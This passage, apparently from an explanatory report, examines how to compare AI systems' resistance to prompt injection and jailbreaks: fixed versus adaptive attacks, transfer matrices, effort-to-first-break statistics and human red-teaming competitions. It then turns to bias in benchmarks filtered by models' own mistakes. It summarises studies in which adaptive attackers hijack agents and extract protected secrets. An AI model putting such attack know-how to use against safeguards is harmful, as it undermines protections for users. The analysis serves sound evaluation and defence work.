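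The difference in safeguards is a larger concern. Anthropic switched off its special protections against prompt injection but kept its general safety filters, while OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The comparison is therefore between two configurations rather than two bare models. It also matters whether either model was a target in the competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to the models they were targeting. Anthropic excludes models that were targets from its results for this reason.

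With those reservations, the two figures can be compared as measures of resistance to one collection of existing attacks. They don't measure how well either system would resist someone who studied it and developed new attacks. Neither figure is the chance of a breach in real use, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same distinction about OpenAI's earlier results.

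## How can each system be given an equally strong attacker?

Success rates from different attacks are comparable only if the attackers are equally strong. This can mean that they send the same inputs, follow the same procedure with the same budget, or keep going until they succeed. Each meaning leads to a different test, and the tests can rank the same systems differently.

### The same attacks on every system

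The simplest design is a fixed test, in which evaluators collect attacks that have worked before and run all of them on every system. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PromptArmor*, using AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent handles emails, payments and bookings. They ran the same four attacks on every defence and counted a case as a successful attack if any of the four worked. Attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases with no defence, 38.6% with a defence called DataSentinel, 3.2% with one called MELON and none with the best version of their own defence, PromptArmor.

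Because the inputs are identical, a gap between two scores can't come from one system having faced harder attacks. But developers can train or tune a system on those inputs, or on similar ones, and the test then measures whether the system recognises them. For example, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on their own collection of attack pages. Retraining cut the success rate of attacks on a web-browsing agent from 87% to zero. It also raised the detector's false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pages from 1.1% to 76.7%, which a test using only the attack pages would have missed.

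Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) exposed the same problem in image classifiers. They adapted known attacks to published defences that had looked strong, and broke them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models in much the same way. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. MELON, which had let through 3.2% of attacks in Shi and colleagues' test, failed in 71% to 95% of cases, depending on the model it protected. The two studies used different models and cases, so adaptation does not explain all of the increase. PromptArmor was not among the twelve, but Shi and colleagues report that it withstood attacks designed against it.

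Fixed attacks are still useful for finding systems that lack basic protection. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by experts. It tested these attacks on four companies' flagship models and counted an attack only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

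| Model | Random attacks that worked | Expert-guided attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts' attacks narrowed the gap between Grok and Gemini from a factor of 3.5 to 1.7 but didn't change their order. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target. They say that passing doesn't make a model secure, but failing shows that its developer hasn't adopted protections that other companies already use.

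### The same procedure on each system

An evaluator can instead run the same attacking program on every system, giving it the same information and budget and starting it afresh each time. The program then uses the same method to find different attacks for each system.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing defences, using five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases and six adaptive attackers on 40 cases. The table shows the highest success rate of any attack against each defence when the defence protected Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

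| Defence | Highest rate, fixed attacks | Highest rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |

The average of these rates across the seven defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. The ranking on Qwen3-4B also changed. MetaSecAlign stayed first, but PIGuard fell from second to joint fourth and Sandwiching rose from fourth to second. The ranking changes more when each defence is scored by its average over all attacks of one kind. PIGuard then goes from narrowly the best of the seven on fixed attacks (3.3%) to the worst on adaptive ones (33.8%), slightly worse than no defence (32.1%).

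Some of the rise may come from the choice of cases. He, Wang and colleagues picked the 40 cases because a simple attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence. The highest rate against the undefended model also rose by 11 points, even though there was no defence to adapt to. With 40 cases, each case counts for 2.5 points, so the results for MetaSecAlign, Sandwiching and MELON on adaptive attacks differ by single cases. PIGuard's rise of 44 points is much harder to explain in these ways.

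Zhang and colleagues' web-agent benchmark, published in November 2026, tests every defence on the same attack pages. There are 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that reads a page's code as well as a screenshot and one that sees only the screenshot. For each page and each defence, an attacking program had up to ten tries to adapt the page, and it carried nothing over from one defence to another. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times and scored only those runs, so a chance success during the search didn't count.

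The leading defence changed for both agents after adaptation. For the agent that reads code, the attack success rate rose from 15.9% on the original pages to 80.6% against a defence called SnapGuard, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against one called DeAction. This put DeAction ahead, although it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on ordinary pages. For the screenshot-only agent, the rate against SnapGuard rose from 24.3% to 78.3%, and SnapGuard lost its lead to a defence called ICD, against which the rate rose from 36.9% to 69.8%. These changes are hard to see in averages. Across all eleven defences for the agent that reads code, the mean attack success rate rose only from 81% to 92%, because most of them had hardly stopped attacks on the original pages.

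The same attack program can be stronger against some systems than others. Zhang and colleagues' attacker received SnapGuard's internal measurements after each try, but it saw only the agent's replies and actions when a defence consisted solely of extra instructions to the agent. A defence that reveals more about its decisions gives the attacker more information to use. This is a real weakness if attackers would see the same information once the defence is deployed. Otherwise, the test penalises the defence for revealing information that its users could keep private.

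### Every set of attacks on every system

In a *transfer matrix*, each row is a set of attacks developed on one system, and each column is a system tested against them. This extends the earlier two-by-two table to any number of systems. If one system does better in every row, the ranking doesn't depend on which set of attacks the evaluator used.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their adapted pages also worked on two other agents, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, under the same defences. Attack success averaged 84.1% and 94.7% when the agents read the page's code, and 92.2% and 83.9% when they saw only screenshots. An attacker could therefore practise on one agent and use the results on another. They did not try pages adapted to one defence on a different one, so these figures don't help to rank the defences.

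In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took up to nine successful attacks from a public competition for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on the 13 competition models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus.

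A single score from such a matrix depends on how many attacks each row contributes. Opus had rarely failed, so it supplied under 2% of the attacks, and the weaker models supplied most. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, at 8.5%. On the pooled attacks its rate was 45%, below Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Giving every row equal weight would stop the weak models from dominating the score, but Opus's 44 attacks would count as much as several hundred from another model, so chance would affect the score more.

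A matrix also favours new systems, just as OpenAI's prompts from its past models favoured GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed on 16% of the pooled attacks, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody in the competition had developed attacks against it. To treat a new system equally, evaluators would have to develop new attacks against it and run them on all the old systems too.

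### The effort needed for a first success

Once nearly every system fails, evaluators have to compare how much effort it takes to cause a first failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which one attack query per scenario was enough to make the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

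Some attacks will not have succeeded when the evaluator stops, so the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than, say, 800 queries. Statisticians call such data *censored*, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their search program needed, counting only the cases in which it succeeded within 800. With GPT-5 Mini as the model, the median was 110 for MELON and 73.5 for Spotlighting, which makes MELON look harder to beat. But the program succeeded in 71% of cases against MELON and only 47% against Spotlighting, so over all cases MELON's median is below 800 queries and Spotlighting's is above. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) and *SIR* (2026) also average over successful attempts only. *SIR* points out that this makes the weaker of two attackers look better than it is, because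 its few successes come on the easiest tasks.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply to attacks. If dᵢ systems or tasks fail at step i, out of nᵢ that were still unbroken and under test, the estimated share that survives past step t is

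S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Suppose testers attack ten tasks and break two in the first hour. They then abandon four of the unbroken tasks and break two of the remaining four in the second hour. Counting the abandoned tasks as safe gives a failure rate of 40%, and ignoring them gives 67%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that survives two hours is 8/10 × 2/4 = 40%, so the estimated failure rate is 60%. This estimate assumes that the abandoned tasks were no harder than the others. If testers gave up on the tasks that seemed hopeless, 60% is too high.

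Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve in one number by adding up the share of tasks broken by each step. They allow ten attack strategies per task. A system that fails on 60% of tasks, always on the first strategy, scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. A system that fails on the same 60%, but only on the tenth strategy, scores 0.6. Both systems have the same attack success rate.

Effort can also be measured per successful attack, in queries or money. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average amount spent per task, including failed tasks, by the success rate, and compares the result with that for the same model without a defence. If attackers use 8 queries per task and succeed on 40% of tasks, each success takes 20 queries. If a success against the undefended model takes 2.5 queries, the defence makes attacks take eight times as many. The formula is undefined when no attack succeeds, so Timm and colleagues report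 a statistical lower bound on the cost in that case. They estimate that finding a broadly effective attack by random search costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A single run is an unreliable measure of the effort needed to break a defence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive attacker, in rounds of ten attacks, to extract secrets that a model had been told to protect. Five defences failed after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds, and two that filtered the model's output were unbroken after 500. The longest-lasting of the five took about seven times as many rounds to break as the shortest, but each figure comes from one run. Even if two defences had the same small chance of failing in every round, their results would differ by a factor of seven or more about a quarter of the time.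 The evidence for the two unbroken defences is stronger, because each held through three more runs of 500 rounds. However, the filter and the scoring program looked for the same kind of exact text match, so both would have missed a leak in any other form.

### What a failed search cannot show

Let v(A) and v(B) be the success rates of the best possible attackers on systems A and B, within the limits that the threat model sets. Apart from chance and judging errors, a real attacker's measured success rate on a system can't exceed these values. Suppose attackers succeed on 40% of goals against A and 20% against B. Then v(A) is at least 40% and v(B) is at least 20%, but v(B) could still be 90%. To prove that A is weaker, the evaluator would need to show that v(B) is below 40%, which failed attacks can't do.

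In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how loose such a bound can be. They ran 11 attack methods on five models, with up to 100 queries per request. Against one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Rainbow Teaming never succeeded, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 97% of requests.

An adaptive attacker can do worse than a fixed one. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against explicit rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. A competent adaptive attacker could have replayed the fixed attacks, so the best adaptive rate should be at least 4.2%, apart from random variation. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that one hand-written attack on one weak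 model doesn't establish that Progent is robust.

An upper bound has to come from how a system is built. For example, some defences make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. These defences suit only some tasks, and Nasr and colleagues left them out because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

The lower-bound problem applies to claims about the best possible attacker. If a buyer only wants to know how often a particular program succeeds within 100 queries, 40% and 20% are ordinary estimates that the buyer can compare directly.

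### Making the comparison less dependent on one attacker

Using several attackers helps because a single one may happen to suit one system. In He, Wen and colleagues' tests, an attack called BoN succeeded more often on both gpt-oss models (92% and 71%) than on GPT-4o (54.5%), but another attack, TAP, succeeded less often on the gpt-oss models (58% and 22.5%) than on GPT-4o (85%). A buyer who saw the results of only one attack would have reached a different conclusion depending on which attack it was.

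An extra attacker raises the lower bound only if it achieves a higher rate than the attackers already tried. In He, Wang and colleagues' study, one attacker produced the highest rate against all seven defences on Qwen3-4B, so the other five didn't change any of those figures.

Evaluators can also publish success rates for every budget up to the maximum. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP beat BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. The ranking of two systems can also reverse as the budget grows. A curve of these rates shows whether attacks were still making progress when the evaluator stopped, though they may still improve after the curve flattens. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but in Deep and colleagues' experiments, long periods with almost no progress ended in a sudden breakthrough, once as late as round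 277. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) eventually succeeded on every prompt for every model, but the hardest prompt took 6 rounds on one model and 926 on another, so a small budget would have made some prompts look safe.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) objects to forcing one budget on every attack method, because a method may not work as its designers intended if it has to stop early. This problem matters most when comparing attack methods. To compare systems, an evaluator can let each method have its own budget and keep it the same across systems.

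The stopping rule should also be public. A company that attacks a rival's product until it fails, but stops testing its own after a few hours without a failure, will make its own product look more robust. For every model they test, Talokar and colleagues stop at the first successful attack or after ten strategies of up to ten turns each.

Finally, evaluators should check that the attacker can beat a system known to be weak. Otherwise they can't tell a strong defence from a broken attacker. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, four models each made 100 attempts to break into a computer with known security holes. GPT-4o-mini got into at least one service every time, but Claude failed in 31 of its attempts, mostly because of software errors on the attacker's side.

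Deep and colleagues had each model attack a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst result. Claude may be better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them. Using the same attacker against all three models would have ruled out the second explanation.

### Human red-teamers

People still find weaknesses that automated attackers miss, but it is harder to give each system equally strong human attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared a competition with more than 500 participants against their search program on 29 scenarios. Together, the participants succeeded on every scenario, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Human red-teaming can therefore be much stronger than an automated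 attack or about as strong, depending on whether the evaluator counts the successes of a crowd or of one person.

Gray Swan has run some of the largest public competitions, with partners including the UK's AISI and its US counterpart. In one competition in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and the two government institutes coordinated the judging. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition focused on hijacking agents by prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that competition had run six times by August 2026, and a bug bounty on agents in commercial use followed.

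Participants learn as they go, so the order of testing matters. OpenAI's o3 was added to the 2025 competition late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because people had already practised their attacks. In the later competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether someone discovers such an attack before most people have finished attacking that model.

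People may also know one company's products better than another's, or try harder against a famous name. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so their order was effectively random. This method suits a comparison of policies but is less suitable for predicting attacks in real use, where a popular product may attract the people who know it best.

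Random names don't equalise the effort spent attacking each model, because participants could switch models freely. They made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues reply that most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, that success rates showed no clear link with the number of attackers, and that the ranking stayed largely stable during the competition. These points are decent support for a gap as large as the one between Gemini's attack success rate of 8.5% and Opus's 0.5%, but they are much less convincing for the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

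Prizes influence where people spend their time. The 2025 competition paid for the total number of successes, which rewards attacking weak models, and for being first to break a model, which rewards attacking strong ones. Nasr and colleagues paid for the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to continue after they had succeeded.

Their results show how much human behaviour can distort a success rate. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submitted attacks succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected the model, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text shouldn't make the same attacks work more often, so the attacks probably differed because of who took part, what they had learned or how long they kept submitting variations of something that worked.

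Evaluators could deal with most of these problems by assigning each tester to one system at random and giving everyone the same number of hours. Differences in skill and familiarity would then even out across the groups, though this might take many testers because a few experts find a large share of the successful attacks. The evaluators should compare results by tester rather than by attempt, since one person's attempts are not independent of each other.

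If testers are scarce, each can attack both systems, with half starting on A and half on B. Suppose practice raises the success rate by 10 points on whichever system comes second. If everyone started with A, B would look 10 points worse than it is. With half starting on each, both rates rise by 5 points and the gap between them stays the same. This works only if practice on A helps against B as much as practice on B helps against A. Dziemian and colleagues' matrix suggests that it often doesn't, because attacks developed on robust models transferred to weak ones far better than the reverse. When practice helps unequally, the evaluator should compare only the results from the first system each tester attacked.

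## Is a test built from one model's mistakes fair to other models?

Benchmark builders look for failures as well, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. GLUE, a collection of language tasks published in 2018, stopped separating the best models within a year. Many builders now use models to find harder items, and those models or closely related ones often appear in the final ranking.

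A test built from one model's mistakes is biased against that model and, to a lesser degree, against its relatives. It seems roughly fair for comparing unrelated models, as long as they score well above guessing. Any test that keeps the items models fail also accumulates items with wrong answer keys.

### Filtering old items and writing new ones

One method starts from an existing dataset and removes the items that the source model finds easy. Phang and colleagues studied a filter called AFLite, which they adapted so that it never trains on the test items it selects. It works as follows:

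1. Train the source model briefly on the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the training items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part, using only those numbers.
3. Run each classifier on the training items it has not seen and on all the test items.
4. Give each item a score, which is the share of classifiers that get it right.
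5. Remove the test items whose score reaches a set threshold, along with a limited number of the easiest training items.
6. Repeat with what is left until a round removes few training items.

An item is kept if simple classifiers can't predict its answer from the source model's representation of it. With most source models, the first round of filtering alone removed more than half of the test items.

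The other method is to pay people to write new items. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people write items that a model gets wrong and other people check that the writer's answer is right. The website's first task continued ANLI. ANLI writers saw a passage and one of three labels (follows from the passage, contradicts it, or neither) and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. The source model was BERT-Large in the first round and a group of RoBERTa-Large models in the second and third.

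Dynabench produces two measurements. The first is the share of attempts to fool a model that succeed, which is an own-situation score. In ANLI's later rounds, it fell below one in ten. The second is each model's score on a test made from the successful items, which excludes every attempt that the source model handled well. The failed attempts also cost money. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for an item in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind.

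### Eighteen source models, four datasets

Phang and colleagues used 18 language models as source models, from small research models to the strongest of the time. They filtered two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI) and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the scores over repeated runs.

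Filtering with a stronger source model left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest source model, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which source model did the filtering, even among models that did not share its pretrained base. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

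Models did especially badly on items filtered with their own pretrained base. None rose in the ranking, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

Chance, rather than unfairness in the test, could explain much of the reshuffling. If the remaining items are so hard that models mostly guess, their scores bunch together and their order depends on luck. Suppose 18 equally good models each have a 40% chance of getting any item right, independently. On a test of 1,000 items, the best would typically beat the worst by between five and six percentage points. Scores on the filtered MNLI and SNLI sets lay between about 35% and 45%, so small differences could move a model several places.

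Luck is a weaker explanation for the source models' own losses. It would lower a model that started at the top, which can only fall, but it would also raise some models in the middle. But Phang and colleagues found no model that rose when they filtered with its own base.

The filter also tended to keep items on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and at least three had to agree. Stronger source models left items with lower agreement, while the items removed in the first round had high agreement. The low-agreement items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. A comparison on the filtered set therefore uses the items whose correct answers are least certain.

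Results on ANLI were similar. In the second and third rounds, most models got about a third of the items right, which is what guessing would achieve, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower. The tested copy had been trained only on MNLI and SNLI, not on earlier ANLI items, so it was similar but not identical to the models the writers had fooled. It still misjudged many of the sentences the writers had selected because other RoBERTa models misjudged them. There is less evidence on written items than on filtered ones, because the 18 models included only two that writers had tried to fool.

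A test built from one model's mistakes has the same form as the "evil" problem, but that model's developer can avoid this by training a new model that the test was not built against.

### How large is the penalty?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment that helps to locate the bias. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions to fool BERT, questions to fool another model, or questions with no model present. Every group saw the same passages. The table shows how often BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, gave exactly the right answer.

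| Questions | BERT (source model) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fool BERT, and did | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written with no model present | 32.5% | 32.7% |

BERT scored zero because of the selection rule, which counted a question as fooling BERT only if BERT's answer was far from the right one. The two models scored equally on the control questions, so the 7-point gap in the top row isn't evidence that either is better. However, RoBERTa's score also fell by 25 points, so most of the difficulty was common to both models.

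In the middle row, which includes the questions that failed to fool BERT, BERT did no worse than RoBERTa, even though people had written all the questions to fool BERT. The penalty therefore came from discarding the failed attempts, not from the writers' intentions. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight because BERT and a third model have identical scores in several columns of the published table, which may be a copying error.

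Most builders of recent tests filter items with a panel of models. Suppose four models answer each item, and the builder keeps the items that fewer than two of them solve. One model's answer then affects whether an item is kept only if exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the builder keeps the item if the model fails it and drops it if the model solves it, so every item that depends on the model's vote counts against the model. Li uses this reasoning to prove that a model's own vote can't raise its score.

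Li also measured the size of the effect by drawing random panels from archived results and swapping members for outside models. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 coding tasks, the vote lowered a panel member's score by 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel and by 0.39 with 96. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64.

Part of the penalty remains when a model answers the same tasks again. BigCodeBench presents its tasks in two prompt formats, so Li had panels of eight vote using their answers to one format, then scored their answers to the other. Panel members lost 1.24 points on the second set of answers, compared with 4.05 on the answers used for voting. About two thirds of the penalty therefore came from mistakes that did not carry over to the other format. More of the penalty might remain if the models reran the same prompts.

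A test built from some models' mistakes lowers the scores of related models too, but by less. Li compared panels that drew four of their eight members from one line of models, such as Qwen or GPT, with panels that had only one member from that line. Models from the line that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on tasks from the panels with four members, relative to similar models from other lines.

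### A panel with four Llama-2 models

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models. Li had archived MMLU results for five of the eight, and compared those models with others of similar overall accuracy that were not used in the filtering. On the remaining questions, the five lost an average of 1.68 points relative to the comparison models. Among the five, Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Yi-6B gained 1.06.

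These results support both readings of Phang and colleagues' findings. Li compared how 75 systems ranked on the surviving questions and on all the questions. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 swapped order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. But most of the swaps involved systems that scored close to 25% on the surviving questions, which is what guessing gives. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets. Li chose the 30% cut after seeing the results.

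Systems derived from Llama-2 were the other exception. When Li added 79 systems derived from the source models, 36 rank reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain this. Li drew random subsets that matched the surviving questions on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 swapped order on the real set, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. The panel may not explain the whole effect, because MMLU-Pro's builders later reviewed the questions by hand, and the published set doesn't separate the effects of the two steps.

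A buyer could therefore use MMLU-Pro with little worry to compare two capable systems unrelated to its source models, but should be careful if either system descends from Llama-2.

### Benchmarks renewed against each new model

ANLI and Dynabench renew the test against each improved model, so no model benefits for long from being new. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes what this process can achieve, measuring success by the error rate of the resulting models. It doesn't show whether a renewed test ranks two competing models correctly.

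In the theory, developers can always train a model that fails on at most a share e of whatever data they have. The loop is:

1. Developers train a model on the current dataset.
2. Annotators find all the items that this model gets wrong.
3. Organisers make the next dataset by mixing the starting data and the errors of every model so far, in equal parts.

The final system takes a majority vote of all the models. If e were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so three models would be enough for a perfect vote.

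Let e be 0.1. The first model fails on at most 10% of items, and these failures make up half of the second dataset. The second model fails on at most 10% of that dataset, so even if all its mistakes are in that half, it repeats at most 20% of the first model's mistakes. The two models therefore fail together on at most 2% of all items. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and a similar argument limits the overlaps with the third model. The error after three rounds is at most a constant times e², provided that the starting data resemble the items that matter.

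Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can remain at e²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight them. This is because old mistakes make up less of the data as rounds are added. By the tenth dataset, each model's errors are only a tenth of the total, so a new model could fail completely on one of these sets and still meet the 10% error target.

A two-level design does better. The organisers run three rounds, treat the resulting vote as a single model, collect its errors and start another three rounds on the new mixture. After three such cycles, a vote of the three votes has an error of order e³. A further proof shows that the second level cannot square the error again to give e⁴.

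| Design | Order of the error | With e = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed dataset | e | 10% |
| Three rounds | e² | 1% |
| More rounds, worst case | e² | 1% |
| Two levels, nine rounds in all | e³ | 0.1% |

The limit on extra rounds is a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop on a set of small pictures and on SNLI. They kept only items that a model of the same kind had classified correctly, so zero error was possible in principle. The average error still levelled off above zero on both datasets.

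Mislabelled items make the problem worse. Suppose each item has two possible answers and 20% of the labels are random. Any model gets about half of those wrong, which is 10% of all items. With e = 0.1, it may also fail on up to 10% elsewhere, so at least half of its errors are on randomly labelled items. After one renewal, randomly labelled items make up at least 35% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels is larger than e, these items soon make up a substantial part of the dataset. A model trained on this dataset may do badly on ordinary items.

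### Wrong answer keys survive the filter

That last result does matter for ranking, because the same thing happens to any test that keeps the questions models fail. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer key. If a source model solves 80% of the sound questions and never matches a wrong key, the builder keeps 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so 13% of the test is faulty. If the source model solves 95% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 38%. People therefore have to check the remaining questions more carefully when the source model is better.

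Humanity's Last Exam shows how common faulty reference answers can be. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by the research company FutureHouse, which judged about 29% of the answers in those subjects incorrect or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The organisers later did their own check, which put the error rate at 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had several defensible answers. One, about metal fatigue, assumes a limit of 10 million cycles, so a model that uses the equally standard 1 million loses the mark.

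In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues approved 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The repairs raised seven models' scores on the text-only questions by about 8 to 12 points.

The seven models stayed in the same order, except that the repairs broke a tie, so the errors had understated what the models could do without changing which were ahead. The repairs did change the gaps between models. GPT-5.2 went from 7.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 4.9 behind, and on the questions with a repaired statement or answer it rose from third place to first. However, Zhai and colleagues consulted several frontier models while checking and repairing questions, so the new answers could favour those models' answers.

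Such errors can also arise without filtering, because questions that are hard for models are often hard for reviewers too. After an AI-assisted review, the research group Epoch AI revised or removed 42% of the 350 problems in its benchmark FrontierMath.

### Filtering on frontier models

According to Scale AI, the models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Nobody would choose between these models today, so the bias against them matters mainly for measuring past progress. When a builder rejects every question that any source model solves, those models all start at zero, and a later score of 5% mainly reflects how much their answers vary between runs. A graph that starts with those scores and continues with newer models exaggerates the improvement.

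Newer benchmarks often use a softer rule. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026. A question qualified only if at most three of five named models solved it. Under this rule, a model's answer determines whether a question qualifies only when exactly three of the other four models solve it.

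The formal rule was not the only pressure, however. Many contributors rewrote their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the question had already passed. No formula gives the size of that effect, but the scores offer a hint:

| Model | Single attempt during filtering | Average over 20 later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 15% |

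All three did better on fresh attempts, as they would if the answers used in the vote were penalized. This is weak evidence of a penalty, because the two stages may have differed in other ways. GPT-5.5's first place is safe either way, since it led by a wide margin despite any penalty.

The questions did not stay difficult. In September 2026, with web search and usually code execution available, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 of the 100 questions in a single attempt. Six of the nine configurations that Stump and colleagues tested scored between 85 and 91. Chance alone moves a score near 90 by about 3 points, so the test no longer separates the leaders well. None of these models had taken part in the filtering. Their scores bunch near the top of the scale for much the same reason that the scores on filtered MNLI bunched near the bottom.

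Selection can also favour the source models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions only if at least two of five model families refused them. Refusing is the right answer, so a family's vote can only help that family's score. To check for this bias, the paper compares 15 models from those families with three models from other families. It also tests whether Claude Sonnet 4, which was both a filter and a model under test, scores higher than other models in its family.

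### Removing or measuring the bias

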